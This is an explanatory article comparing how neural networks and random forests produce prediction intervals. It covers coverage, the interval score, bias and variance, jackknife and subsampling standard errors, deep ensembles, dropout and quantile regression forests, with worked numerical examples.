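# Prediction intervals from neural networks and random forests: why their width and coverage differ

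## Prediction intervals, coverage and the two kinds of model

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome of one new case with a stated probability, called the nominal level. A hospital might use a patient's age, weight and diagnosis to predict, with a probability of 90%, that an operation will last between 87 and 153 minutes. Linear regression has a textbook formula for such ranges. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks, which pass a case's features through layers of weighted sums, have no such formula. In their basic form, both return a single number, so producing an interval takes a further procedure. A network and a forest fitted to the same data can predict about equally well but have intervals of very different width, and one model's intervals may contain the outcome as often as the nominal level states while the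 other's do not.

### One case or an average

Suppose that operation times for patients with the same recorded features follow a normal distribution with an average of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The hospital knows the standard deviation but has to estimate the average from 100 past operations, so the standard error of its estimate is 20/√100 = 2 minutes. If the estimate is 120 minutes, the 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the average for such patients, is 120 ± 1.645 × 2, or 116.7 to 123.3 minutes.

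The length of the next operation will differ from the true average, and the estimated average is itself a little off. The variances of these two errors add up to 20² + 2² = 404, so the 90% prediction interval is 120 ± 1.645 × √404, or 86.9 to 153.1 minutes.

With 10,000 past operations, the confidence interval shrinks to a tenth of its width and runs from 119.7 to 120.3 minutes. The prediction interval runs from 87.1 to 152.9 minutes, only about 20 seconds shorter than before. More data makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not reduce the noise, which is the variation in the outcome that remains when the features are known. Only further features, such as the surgeon's experience, could reduce it. A confidence interval mistaken for a prediction interval therefore covers fewer single operations as the data grow. The earlier interval, from 116.7 to 123.3 minutes, contains about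 13% of them, and the new one about 1%.

The size of the noise can also vary from case to case, which statisticians call heteroskedasticity. Statnett, Norway's grid operator, described an example in March 2026. It forecasts how much balancing power will flow through the cables between Norway and Denmark. The errors are large when the cables have plenty of spare capacity in both directions, but the forecast is almost never wrong when they have none in either direction, because the flow is then exactly zero.

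How much the noise matters overall depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. This is the variance of the conditional mean (the expected outcome given the features) across cases, divided by the average noise variance. If expected operation times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes across patients and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the ratio is 1,600/400 = 4, and even a perfect model explains only four fifths of the variance in operation times. At a ratio of 0.25, a perfect model explains only one fifth.

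### Coverage

An interval covers a case if the outcome falls inside it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) distinguish marginal from conditional coverage. Marginal coverage is the probability that the interval covers a new case drawn at random from the whole population. Conditional coverage is the same probability with the new case's features held fixed. Their example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor is right for 95% of patients on average, but could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they make up 5% of patients and everyone else's interval always covers the outcome.

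A patient would want conditional coverage, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues recount, Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that when features are continuous, any method with guaranteed conditional coverage under every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected width. It helps little to require only, say, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method can meet this requirement by issuing intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would amount to at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution. To come near conditional coverage at a sensible width, a method must assume, for example, that the distribution of outcomes changes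 smoothly with the features. Networks and forests build in different assumptions of this sort.

### Why width means little without coverage

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, measure width as the average distance between the interval's upper and lower ends. They point out that an interval spanning every possible outcome is meaningless, even though its coverage is perfect. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) has the usual aim of minimizing average width while still reaching the target coverage.

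Widths are therefore comparable only at similar coverage, but published tables often compare them at different coverage. *RFpredInterval* (2021), which presents a software package for forest intervals, compares methods on air-quality data with a coverage target of 95%. A quantile regression forest, which estimates the whole distribution of outcomes from similar training cases, covered 99.2% of cases with an average width of 0.55. The package's own method covered 94.8% with a width of 0.22. Some of the difference in width comes from the extra coverage. If errors were normally distributed, going from 95% to 99.2% would multiply the width by 1.35, so the quantile regression forest's width would be roughly 0.41 at 95% coverage. That is still nearly twice 0.22, compared with 2.5 times before the adjustment. On data about abalone, a sea snail, no adjustment is needed because the quantile regression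 forest had both higher coverage and narrower intervals. It covered 97.1% with a width of 8.03, while conformal prediction, which sets the width from errors on held-out cases, covered 95.0% with a width of 9.04.

Averaging over many datasets can hide the problem. *TabReliBench* (2026) compares methods on 81 regression datasets and plots each method's median coverage against its median width. The two medians may come from different datasets, and according to the benchmark's documentation, the plots do not rank methods by width at equal coverage. In the same plots, a newer version of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, has higher coverage than its predecessor but slightly wider intervals, so it would rank below the older version on width alone.

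### The interval score

One way out is a single number that charges for width and for misses together. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends the interval score for forecasts given as ranges. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval),

and lower is better. At a level of 90%, α is 0.1 and each minute outside costs 20 points. Take the interval from 87 to 153 minutes. An operation of 130 minutes scores 66, the width. One of 160 minutes scores 66 + 20 × 7 = 206. A bolder interval from 100 to 140 scores 40 in the first case and 40 + 20 × 20 = 440 in the second. Over many operations with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, the wide interval averages about 83 and the bold one, which covers only 68% of them, about 107. The score is "proper": a forecaster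 gets the lowest average by giving the true quantiles, here the 5% and 95% points of the distribution.

Statnett used the score to compare methods for computing prediction intervals with a nominal level of 80% for forecasts from boosted decision trees. The test set had about 5,600 time steps.

| Source of the interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the training data | 74% | 146 | 307 |
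| Errors on data outside the training set | 79.9% | 175 | 301 |
| Errors in the last 20 time steps | 56% | 148 | 413 |
| Held-out errors, scaled by a predicted error size | 78% | 155 | 269 |

Intervals from training errors are the narrowest, but they score worse than intervals 29 megawatts wider. Intervals from the last 20 time steps have almost the same average width but far lower coverage, because the noise on the cables changes too fast for a 20-step window to capture. Scaling by a predicted error size makes the interval narrow when the cables are full and wide when they are not, and it gives clearly the best score.

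Even at equal marginal coverage, narrower intervals can be worse. Suppose that noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of all cases and 5 in the other half. Intervals with 90% coverage in both groups have an average width of 9.9. If the intervals are widened to 99% coverage in the low-noise group and shortened to 81% in the high-noise group, marginal coverage is still 90%. The average width falls to 9.1, because the same change in coverage requires a smaller change in width where noise is small. But the interval score worsens from 12.4 to 13.6. A comparison based only on marginal coverage and average width would favour the second set of intervals, even though it covers too few of the high-noise cases.

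### How a random forest predicts

A decision tree sorts training cases into groups by a series of splits, such as whether a patient is older than 60. At each step the algorithm picks the feature and the cut-point that most reduce the squared differences between the outcomes and their group's average. The final groups are the tree's leaves. A new case follows the splits to a leaf, and the prediction is the average outcome of the training cases there.

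A tree with small leaves follows its training data closely, and changing a few cases can produce a quite different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. The algorithm draws n cases with replacement from the n training cases, grows a tree on them, and repeats this several hundred times. At each split it considers only a random subset of the features, by convention about a third of them in regression, so that one strong feature does not determine the first split in every tree. If each tree's prediction has variance v and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance ρv + (1 − ρ)v/B. Growing more trees shrinks the second term toward zero, but the first term falls only if the trees become less correlated, which is why the algorithm restricts the features at each split.

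A forest's prediction is also a weighted average of the training outcomes, in which a training case gets more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the new case. The prediction therefore never falls outside the range of those outcomes.

Because the samples are drawn with replacement, each training case is missing from about 37% of them: (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/e as the number of cases n grows. The case is called "out of bag" for the trees grown on those samples. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 have never used a given patient's outcome, so their average is a fair prediction for that patient. The difference between the actual outcome and this prediction is the patient's out-of-bag error. Out-of-bag errors are close to the errors a forest makes on new cases, and they can be calculated without setting any data aside. Ordinary training errors are too small to estimate errors on new cases,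 which is also why Statnett's intervals from training errors covered 74% of outcomes instead of 80%.

### How a neural network predicts

A neural network is a single function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the output is a final weighted sum.

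Gradient descent fits the weights. It starts from small random values, computes how the average squared error on the training cases would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

In practice each step uses a small random batch of cases, and training passes through the data many times. The error has many local minima, so two runs from different random starts usually produce somewhat different networks.

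Neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. If body weight in grams and age in years enter the same sum, body weight dominates at the start of training, and it is hard to find one step size for gradient descent that suits both. Practitioners therefore rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one. Trees don't need rescaling, because a split depends only on the order of a feature's values.

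A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. Early stopping and weight decay are two common ways to limit this. Early stopping tracks the error on a validation set not used for fitting, and ends training when that error begins to rise. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training error, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights towards zero and makes the function smoother. Both need tuning, and both affect how closely the fitted function follows individual cases. A single network trained on all of the data has no equivalent of a random forest's out-of-bag cases, so measuring its errors on cases not used for fitting requires setting data aside or fitting repeatedly.

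### Noise, variance and bias

Write the outcome of a new case as f(x) plus noise, where f(x) is the true conditional mean, and write f̂(x) for the model's prediction. Over repeated training sets, the expected squared error for a case with features x is

noise variance + variance of f̂(x) + (average of f̂(x) − f(x))².

The variance of the fit measures how much predictions would scatter if one refitted the model to new training sets. The difference in the last term is the bias, the error that would remain after averaging over all those fits. The three parts add because the noise in a new case is independent of the training data and the deviations of the fits from their own average have mean zero.

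Two equally accurate models can have prediction intervals of different widths, because accuracy measures only the total error, while the width depends on which parts of that error the interval procedure includes. In an invented example, a network and a forest both predict operation times, with a noise variance of 400. The network has a variance of 60 and a bias of 1 minute, and the forest has a variance of 12 and a bias of 7 minutes. Adding the noise, variance and squared bias gives 461 for each, a typical error of about 21.5 minutes. A 90% interval based only on the variance of the fit would be ±12.7 minutes for the network and ±5.7 for the forest, far too narrow for both. Including the noise widens the intervals to ±35.3 and ±33.4, and an interval based on the total error would be about ±35 minutes for either model. Real networks and forests may well divide their errors the other way round.

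Dewolf and colleagues sort interval methods into Bayesian methods, ensembles, direct estimation and conformal prediction. For networks and forests, the main division is between three ways to derive an interval. Refitting the model on resampled data measures the variance of the fit, and *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) uses this approach to build confidence intervals for networks. Learning the spread of outcomes measures the noise among cases with similar features. Recording errors on held-out cases measures the combined error from noise, variance and bias.

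## Intervals from refitting the model on resampled data

A prediction depends on which cases are in the training set. If the hospital had recorded a different 1,000 operations, its forest or network would predict a somewhat different time for the same patient. Statisticians who build intervals by refitting define a prediction's uncertainty as how much it would have changed with different training data. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, put the question as "What would our results look like if we regenerated these data".

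The hospital has only one training set, so it has to imitate new ones by resampling. Bootstrap samples are drawn with replacement, as a forest does for its trees. A subsample contains only some of the training cases, drawn without replacement. Fitting the model to many such samples gives many predictions for the same patient. Their scatter, adjusted for the sampling scheme, estimates the standard error of the prediction. The prediction plus or minus 1.645 standard errors is a 90% confidence interval, but not yet a prediction interval.

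### Standard errors from a forest's own trees

Refitting a whole forest takes a lot of computation, since growing a 500-tree forest on each of 200 bootstrap samples means growing 100,000 trees. But the trees in a single forest already come from different bootstrap samples, and *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) shows how to get a standard error from those trees alone. The calculation is based on how strongly the average of the trees' predictions depends on each training case. The spread of the individual predictions would overstate the standard error, because a single tree varies far more than the average of 500.

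A jackknife removes one training case at a time and records how far the result moves. The infinitesimal jackknife lowers the weight of each case by a tiny amount instead. For a forest, the effect of doing so equals a covariance across trees. Let Nᵢ be the number of times case i appears in a tree's bootstrap sample, and t(x) the tree's prediction for a new case with features x. The estimated variance of the forest's prediction is

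V(x) = Σᵢ Cov(Nᵢ, t(x))².

Suppose one past operation took 300 minutes. If trees with two or three copies of it predict longer times for the new patient than trees without it, the covariance is large, and the forest's prediction depends heavily on that one case. The formula is easiest to check when each "tree" predicts the average outcome in its bootstrap sample. The covariance for case i is then (yᵢ − ȳ)/n, and the sum of the squared covariances is the usual variance of a mean, which gave the hospital's standard error of 2 minutes.

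With a limited number of trees, each covariance contains random error. The formula squares the covariances before adding up all n of them, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They inflate the estimate by about nv/B, where v is the variance among the trees' predictions and B is the number of trees. For a forest of 500 trees trained on 1,000 operations, with a true variance of 12 and a variance of 100 among its trees, the raw formula gives about 12 + 1,000 × 100/500 = 212. Wager and colleagues subtract the excess, which makes the estimate right on average but still noisy. By their approximation, its standard deviation in this example would be about 9.5 with 500 trees and 1.3 with 5,000. Reliable standard errors can therefore require many more trees than good predictions do.

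The ordinary jackknife also has a forest version, which compares the average of the trees grown without case i with the average of all trees. It tends to overestimate the variance because it counts the joint effects of two or more cases several times. The infinitesimal jackknife leaves these effects out and tends to underestimate the variance. On a small prostate cancer dataset, with bagged regressions in place of trees, the ordinary jackknife gave 0.093 and the infinitesimal jackknife gave 0.067. Wager and colleagues recommend the midpoint, 0.08, as less biased.

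Small standard errors mean that a forest's predictions are stable, not that they are accurate. Wager and colleagues trained three forests to recognise spam from 57 features of each e-mail. The forests considered 5, 19 or all 57 features at each split, and classified 95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7% of test e-mails correctly. The 57-feature forest had large standard errors. In the 5-feature forest, almost all were below 0.1 on the probability scale, yet this forest often gave intermediate probabilities to e-mails that the 19-feature forest confidently put in the same class. New training data would have changed those probabilities little.

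### Where the interval is centred

Mentch and Hooker grow each tree on a subsample of k cases instead of a bootstrap sample. The average of such trees belongs to a class of estimators called U-statistics, which average one function over many subsets of the data, and whose distribution approaches a normal curve as the data grow. With m trees, the variance of the average is approximately

(k²/n) ζ₁ + ζₖ/m.

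Here ζₖ is the variance of a single tree's prediction, and its term vanishes as the number of trees grows. The covariance between the predictions of two trees whose subsamples share exactly one training case is ζ₁. To estimate it, Mentch and Hooker pick one case, draw several hundred subsamples that all contain it, grow a tree on each and average the predictions. They repeat this for, say, 50 cases, and the variance of the 50 averages estimates ζ₁. The same trees can also supply the forest's prediction, so estimating the standard error need not require growing more trees.

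The paper tested nominal 95% intervals on 250 simulated datasets in each of four settings. For a straight-line relationship, coverage was 91.2% with 200 training cases and 95.6% with 1,000. For a curved relationship with five features, it was 98.0% with 500 cases and 99.6% with 1,000. The paper attributes the high figures to using too few subsamples, which made the variance estimate too high.

These percentages count how often the interval contained the average prediction of such ensembles, which can differ from the true mean. For the straight line the two nearly agree, at 20.02 and 20. For the curved relationship, Mentch and Hooker's printed formula gives a true mean of 18.6 at the test point, while the ensembles predicted about 17.5 on average. Their theory requires k to grow more slowly than the square root of n, so each tree is grown on few cases and has wide leaves that average over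 dissimilar ones. Mentch and Hooker say that their intervals are valid for the true mean only if the bias disappears fast enough, which nobody had proved for forests of this kind.

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, gave the first conditions under which a forest's predictions are normally distributed around the true mean in large samples. Ordinary trees use each outcome twice, to choose the splits and to compute the leaf averages, so a split that isolates a few unusually long operations produces a leaf whose average is too high. Wager and Athey avoid this with "honest" trees, which choose splits with one part of the data and compute leaf averages with another. The subsample size must grow almost as fast as n, so that leaves become small and the bias shrinks faster than the standard error. If the true mean also changes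 smoothly with the features, the infinitesimal jackknife gives the right standard error in the limit.

Wager and Athey needed a proof because they study the effects of treatments. No one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so no test set can show whether an interval for the drug's effect is right. The hospital, however, can test its prediction intervals by counting how many of the next 500 operation times fall inside them, and a method can pass that test without a proof.

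### Subsampling a neural network

A single network has no trees to reuse, so each resample requires a new round of training. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* adapts the forest methods in four steps:

1. Draw B random subsets of r cases each, without replacement, from the n training cases.
2. Train a separate network on each subset.
3. Average the B predictions for the new case.
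4. For each training case, compute the covariance between its presence in a subset and the prediction of the network trained on that subset. Combine these covariances into a variance.

Let Jᵦᵢ be 1 if subset b contains case i and 0 otherwise, and let fᵦ be the prediction of network b for the new case. A bar marks an average over the B subsets. The covariance for case i is

Vᵢ = (1/B) Σᵦ Zᵦᵢ, where Zᵦᵢ = (Jᵦᵢ − J̄ᵢ)(fᵦ − f̄),

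and the estimated variance of the averaged prediction is

σ̂² = [n(n − 1)/(n − r)²] × [Σᵢ Vᵢ² − (1/(B(B − 1))) Σᵢ Σᵦ (Zᵦᵢ − Vᵢ)²].

The first sum is the infinitesimal jackknife, except that it uses whether a case is in a subset instead of how many times it appears in a bootstrap sample. The second sum corrects for the finite number of subsets by estimating, for each case, how much chance adds to the squared covariance, as nv/B did for the forest. In a simulation with 400 training cases and 1,400 networks, the correction reduced the average standard error from 0.59 to 0.50, close to the actual standard deviation of 0.48.

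The factor in front compensates for overlap between the subsets. With n = 400, one of the subset sizes in the simulations was 400^0.9, or about 220 cases, which makes the factor 400 × 399/180², or about 4.9. Two subsets of that size share more than half their cases on average, so their networks differ less than networks trained on separate datasets would. If each network is replaced by the plain average of its subset's outcomes, the factor makes the first part of the formula exactly equal to the sample variance divided by n.

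The proof that these intervals work in large samples rests on several assumptions. The true mean must be a smooth function, or a chain of smooth functions, of the features. The network must have a suitable size and few nonzero weights. Gradient descent must come close to the lowest achievable training error. The number of subsets must grow at least in proportion to n, so the method needs a lot of computation for large datasets. Single cases must keep enough influence on the prediction that their separate effects outweigh their joint effects.

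The most important assumption is that bias is negligible compared with the standard error. The proof assumes that a network's average error at the new case is at most a constant times the smallest error that any network of the permitted kind could achieve there. Early stopping and weight decay, which the simulations used, reduce variance by accepting some bias. If they are too strong, the interval can be centred too far from the true average even when σ̂ is accurate. The invented network and forest were equally accurate, but the forest had a smaller variance and a bias of 7 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the network. With a perfectly estimated standard error, a 90% confidence interval would contain the true average about 90% of the time for the network but only 35% for the forest.

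### A test on pretrained networks

TabPFN and similar pretrained networks need no refitting, because their weights stay fixed and they take the training cases as input along with the new case's features. Resampling only requires supplying a different table, so checking whether it gives the right answer takes little computation. In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) drew 100 independent training sets of 300 cases from a simulated sine curve with noise. At 20 points, they compared the variance of TabPFN's predictions across these sets with the variance estimated by resampling a single set.

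Both standard methods misestimated the variance. Bootstrap samples gave 1.64 times the actual variance on average, and subsamples of 30 cases, rescaled for their smaller size, gave 0.45 times. Confidence intervals would be roughly 28% too wide with the bootstrap and 33% too narrow with subsampling. To explain the bootstrap's error, Shi and colleagues suggest that TabPFN may respond differently to repeated copies of a case than to new cases. Subsampling may give too low a variance because the rescaling is exact for a plain average, but a network given only 30 cases may predict a much flatter curve than one given 300, and flat curves vary less. The result does not carry over directly to subsets of 220 out of 400 cases, but it shows that a resampling formula can fail on a network even when it is exact for an average.

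A third scheme, the wild bootstrap, came closer to the actual variance. It keeps the features of all training cases and changes only their outcomes. Shi and colleagues predict each training case from four fifths of the data that exclude it and record the errors. They flip the sign of each error at random, add it back to the prediction, and give TabPFN the altered table. They repeat this for 100 or more altered tables and use the standard deviation of TabPFN's predictions across them as the standard error.

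Even so, the resulting 95% confidence intervals had average coverage of only 61% to 84% with 1,000 training cases on seven real tasks, including predictions of income, tree cover and protein stability. The true means are unknown in real data, so Shi and colleagues counted how often an interval contained the prediction of a reference model fitted to a much larger sample. They attribute the low coverage largely to bias, and adding data did not reliably improve coverage. On the income data, coverage fell from 83% to 59% as the number of training cases rose from 100 to 2,000, as would be expected if the standard error shrinks faster than the bias.

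The remedy, TabCUQ, widens the interval on each side by a "bias cushion", the largest distance between any altered prediction and the original one. Average coverage on the seven tasks rose to between 97% and 100%, but much of the gain comes simply from the wider interval. If the altered predictions scatter normally around the original, the largest of 100 distances is about 2.7 standard errors, and the cushion makes the interval 2.4 times as wide. Raising the number of altered tables from 100 to 500 enlarged the cushion by 8.5% to 14.4%, so the width depends partly on computing time.

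The cushion tends to be larger where bias is large. At the edge of a simulated quadratic curve, where the bias was 1.25, the cushion averaged 2.17 and raised coverage from 68% to 94%. The proof that the cushion exceeds the bias applies only to kernel regression, a simpler method that averages nearby outcomes, and no comparable guarantee exists for TabPFN. Coverage also varies between cases. On data about cell-surface proteins, it averaged 97% but was below 90% for about a tenth of the test cases.

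### Deep ensembles and dropout sampling

Training 1,400 networks is impractical for large models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five. Each network in a deep ensemble trains on all the data, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bootstrap samples, which made performance worse. Such samples leave out more than a third of the training cases, and networks lose accuracy with less data. Trees need resampling or another source of randomness to differ from one another, but networks already differ because they end up in different local minima.

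But because the data stay the same, the spread of a deep ensemble answers a different question from the one that Mentch and Hooker pose. The variance of a network's prediction has two parts:

variance across training sets + variance across starting weights.

The first part is the variance that remains after averaging over all possible starting weights. The second is the variance between networks trained on the same data. Suppose the parts are 40 and 20, adding up to the network's variance of 60 in the operation example. Averaging five networks divides only the second part by five, so the ensemble's prediction has a variance of 40 + 4 = 44. The variance among the five networks estimates only the second part, 20, and does not include the 40 that remains after averaging. Ensemble subsampling avoids this problem. Its networks may also start from different weights, but those weights are unrelated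 to which cases are in a subset. They add only random noise to the covariances, and the finite-subset correction removes their contribution on average.

Dropout sampling takes even less computation because it needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random share of the units to zero at each step, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. To make a prediction, the user leaves dropout on and runs the same case through the network perhaps 50 times. The average of the results is the prediction, and their variance measures the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method, interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference, with each run treated as a draw from the networks that remain plausible given the data.

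Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble of networks with shared weights than as an approximation to the Bayesian answer, particularly when the user has not tuned the dropout rate to the data, because any sensible Bayesian approximation has to depend on the training data. Suppose, for example, that dropout acts on a last layer of 100 units, each of which adds 1.2 minutes to a prediction of 120 minutes. If the network scales up the remaining units to keep the average at 120, the variance is 100 × 1.2² × p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. The standard deviation is 12 minutes with p = 0.5 and 4 minutes with p = 0.1. Training adapts the weights to the dropout rate, but the formula does not include the number of training cases.

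Networks and forests also differ in where refitting widens their intervals. A tree's prediction is constant beyond its outermost split, so for a patient much older than any in the training set, each tree returns the same leaf average as for the oldest training patients. The spread among the trees' predictions therefore stops growing with age. A network whose units replace negative values with zero continues in a straight line beyond the data. Networks with different starting weights usually have different slopes there, so their predictions move apart with distance from the data. In a one-dimensional test with 20 training cases, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most far from the training data.

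### Adding the noise

The main objection to all of these methods is that the spread of the refitted models' predictions measures only the uncertainty in the fit. Wager, Hastie and Efron trained a forest on 314 cars to predict fuel consumption in miles per gallon from seven features. When they plotted predictions for 78 other cars with error bars of one standard error, most bars did not reach the actual value. They attributed this to noise that the features could not explain, not to a fault in the standard errors. The forest's prediction for one car, a 1982 Dodge Rampage, was almost exactly right at about 32 miles per gallon, but it had one of the larger standard errors, ±2. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a truck, so a slightly different training set might well have changed its prediction.

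A prediction interval must also include the noise variance, which has to be estimated separately. The average squared error on held-out cases already contains the variance of the fit, so adding the variance of the refits to it counts the variance of the fit twice. For the invented network, this double counting would widen a 90% interval from ±35.3 to ±37.5 minutes. Deep ensembles avoid it by having each network predict a noise variance along with the outcome. The ensemble's variance is the average of the predicted noise variances plus the variance of the predicted outcomes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worked better than the common shortcut of training ordinary networks and using only the spread of their predictions.

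*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much intervals from refitting can leave out. The study used three models to predict the Curie temperature of materials, above which a magnet loses its permanent magnetism, from chemical composition. The first was a bagged forest, an ensemble of random forests in which the spread among the forests' predictions measures uncertainty. The second was a dropout network that also predicted the noise variance. The third was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose standard deviation includes noise. All results are averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

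| Source of the standard deviation | Typical error (K) | Average standard deviation (K) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged forest: spread of refits | 125 | 45 | 0.254 |
| Dropout network: spread of dropout samples | 156 | 36 | 0.256 |
| Dropout network: predicted noise | 156 | 117 | 0.055 |
| Dropout network: both combined | 156 | 123 | 0.039 |
| Gaussian process | 123 | 159 | 0.099 |

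The typical error is the root mean squared error. The calibration error is the average gap between nominal and actual coverage over all nominal levels, and intervals of zero width would score 0.5. The bagged forest was much more accurate than the network, but its standard deviation was only about a third of its typical error. If the forest's errors were normally distributed, its nominal 90% intervals would cover about 45% of outcomes. Actual coverage was probably somewhat higher, because a few very large errors inflate the typical error.

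Intervals from the network's dropout samples alone did just as badly as the forest's. Adding the predicted noise cut the network's calibration error from 0.256 to 0.039, and the dropout spread accounts for only about 8% of the combined variance. Both sets of intervals failed because they left out the noise, so we can learn little from this comparison about how forests and networks themselves differ.

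A spread that is too narrow can still show which predictions to trust. Wager, Moustafa and colleagues sorted the test cases by standard deviation, discarded the most uncertain ones step by step, and tracked the average error of the rest. The error fell fastest for the bagged forest, so its spread ranked the predictions better than the spreads of the other two models. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant would not change this ranking and could make the average width match the size of the errors.

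The ranking was less dependable on a second dataset, with 1,519 measurements of neodymium magnets. The spread of the forests still distinguished more accurate from less accurate predictions of the anisotropy field, which describes how strongly a magnet resists a change in the direction of its magnetization. For magnetization strength, discarding uncertain cases reduced the error only slightly. The network's dropout spread worked well for the anisotropy field, but for magnetization strength the error began to rise again over the last 40% of discarded cases.

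## Intervals from similar cases in a random forest

Refitting shows how much a prediction would change with different training data, but it leaves out the noise. The outcomes of similar past cases show the noise directly. If the hospital had 200 past patients almost identical to the new one, it could sort their operation times and take the range from the 10th shortest to the 10th longest. That range would contain the new patient's time with a probability of about 90%, whatever the shape of the noise. If long overruns were more common than early finishes, the range would extend further above the median than below it.

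When patients are described by more than a few features, hardly any two are nearly identical, so the hospital needs a rule for which past patients count as similar. A random forest already has such a rule in the leaf-sharing weights it uses to make predictions.

### Quantile regression forests

Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, left the growing of the trees unchanged and altered only what the forest stores. An ordinary forest keeps the average outcome in each leaf, while a quantile regression forest keeps every outcome. It turns them into a distribution in four steps:

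1. Send the new case down each tree to its leaf.
2. In each tree, give every training case in that leaf a weight of one divided by the number of training cases there. All other cases get zero.
3. Average each training case's weights over all trees. The result for case i is wᵢ(x).
4. Estimate the probability that the new outcome is at most y by adding up the weights of all training cases with outcomes of y or less:

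F̂(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · 1{yᵢ ≤ y},

where 1{yᵢ ≤ y} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A 90% interval runs from the smallest outcome at which F̂ reaches 0.05 to the smallest at which it reaches 0.95.

Here is an invented forest of four trees and five past operations. The tree columns show the weights for one new patient.

| Operation | Minutes | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Average weight | Running total |
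|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| B | 105 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| C | 120 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 |
| D | 140 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| E | 180 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |

An ordinary forest would predict the weighted average, 123 minutes. The running total passes 0.10 at 105 minutes and 0.90 at 140, so the 80% interval is 105 to 140 minutes. It passes 0.05 at 90 minutes and 0.95 at 180, so the 90% interval is 90 to 180. The width jumps from 35 to 90 minutes because the estimate is coarse with so few cases, and the ends can only fall on outcomes that have already occurred. For the same reason, no interval from this forest can extend beyond 180 minutes.

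A single forest gives intervals at every nominal level, and a higher quantile cannot fall below a lower one. Methods that fit each quantile separately do not guarantee this order. The intervals can differ greatly in width from case to case. In data on daily ozone levels, Meinshausen found that the forest could predict some days five times more accurately than others.

Meinshausen compared the forest with linear quantile regression and single quantile trees on five small datasets, using a loss that the true quantiles minimize. No other method did significantly better than the forest on any dataset. Meinshausen also reported that about 95% of outcomes fell inside the forest's 95% intervals, but the figures for individual datasets are mostly higher. The share was 98.6% for the price of a Big Mac in 69 cities, 98.0% for 506 Boston house prices, 96.6% for abalone and 96.5% for ozone. It was below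 95% only for the smallest dataset, on fuel use in American states, where 46 of 51 outcomes (90.2%) fell inside.

The method is still in use. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) applies it to estimate intervals for given features without assuming a linear relationship.

### Consistency and leaf size

Meinshausen proved that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the training data grow. The proof replaces each outcome with its rank within its own distribution, uᵢ = F(yᵢ | xᵢ). An operation whose duration is at the 30% point for similar patients has a rank of 0.3, whether their typical time is one hour or five. The ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for all patients, which lets Meinshausen separate two sources of error.

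Sampling error arises because only a limited number of neighbours contribute, and it would remain even if all of them had exactly the new case's distribution. Its variance is at most Σ wᵢ²/4. Each weight is at most 1 divided by the number of cases in the smallest leaf. Because the weights add up to 1, Σ wᵢ² has the same upper limit. Sampling error therefore approaches zero as the number of cases in the smallest leaf grows without limit.

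Drift arises because the neighbours have somewhat different features and hence somewhat different distributions. The proof assumes that the distribution changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance, which limits the drift to about

L × Σᵢ wᵢ(x) ‖x − xᵢ‖.

This vanishes if leaves become narrow in every feature. Meinshausen ensures that they do by assuming that each leaf's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, that every feature has some minimum chance of being chosen at each split, and that each split puts at least a fixed share of the cases on each side.

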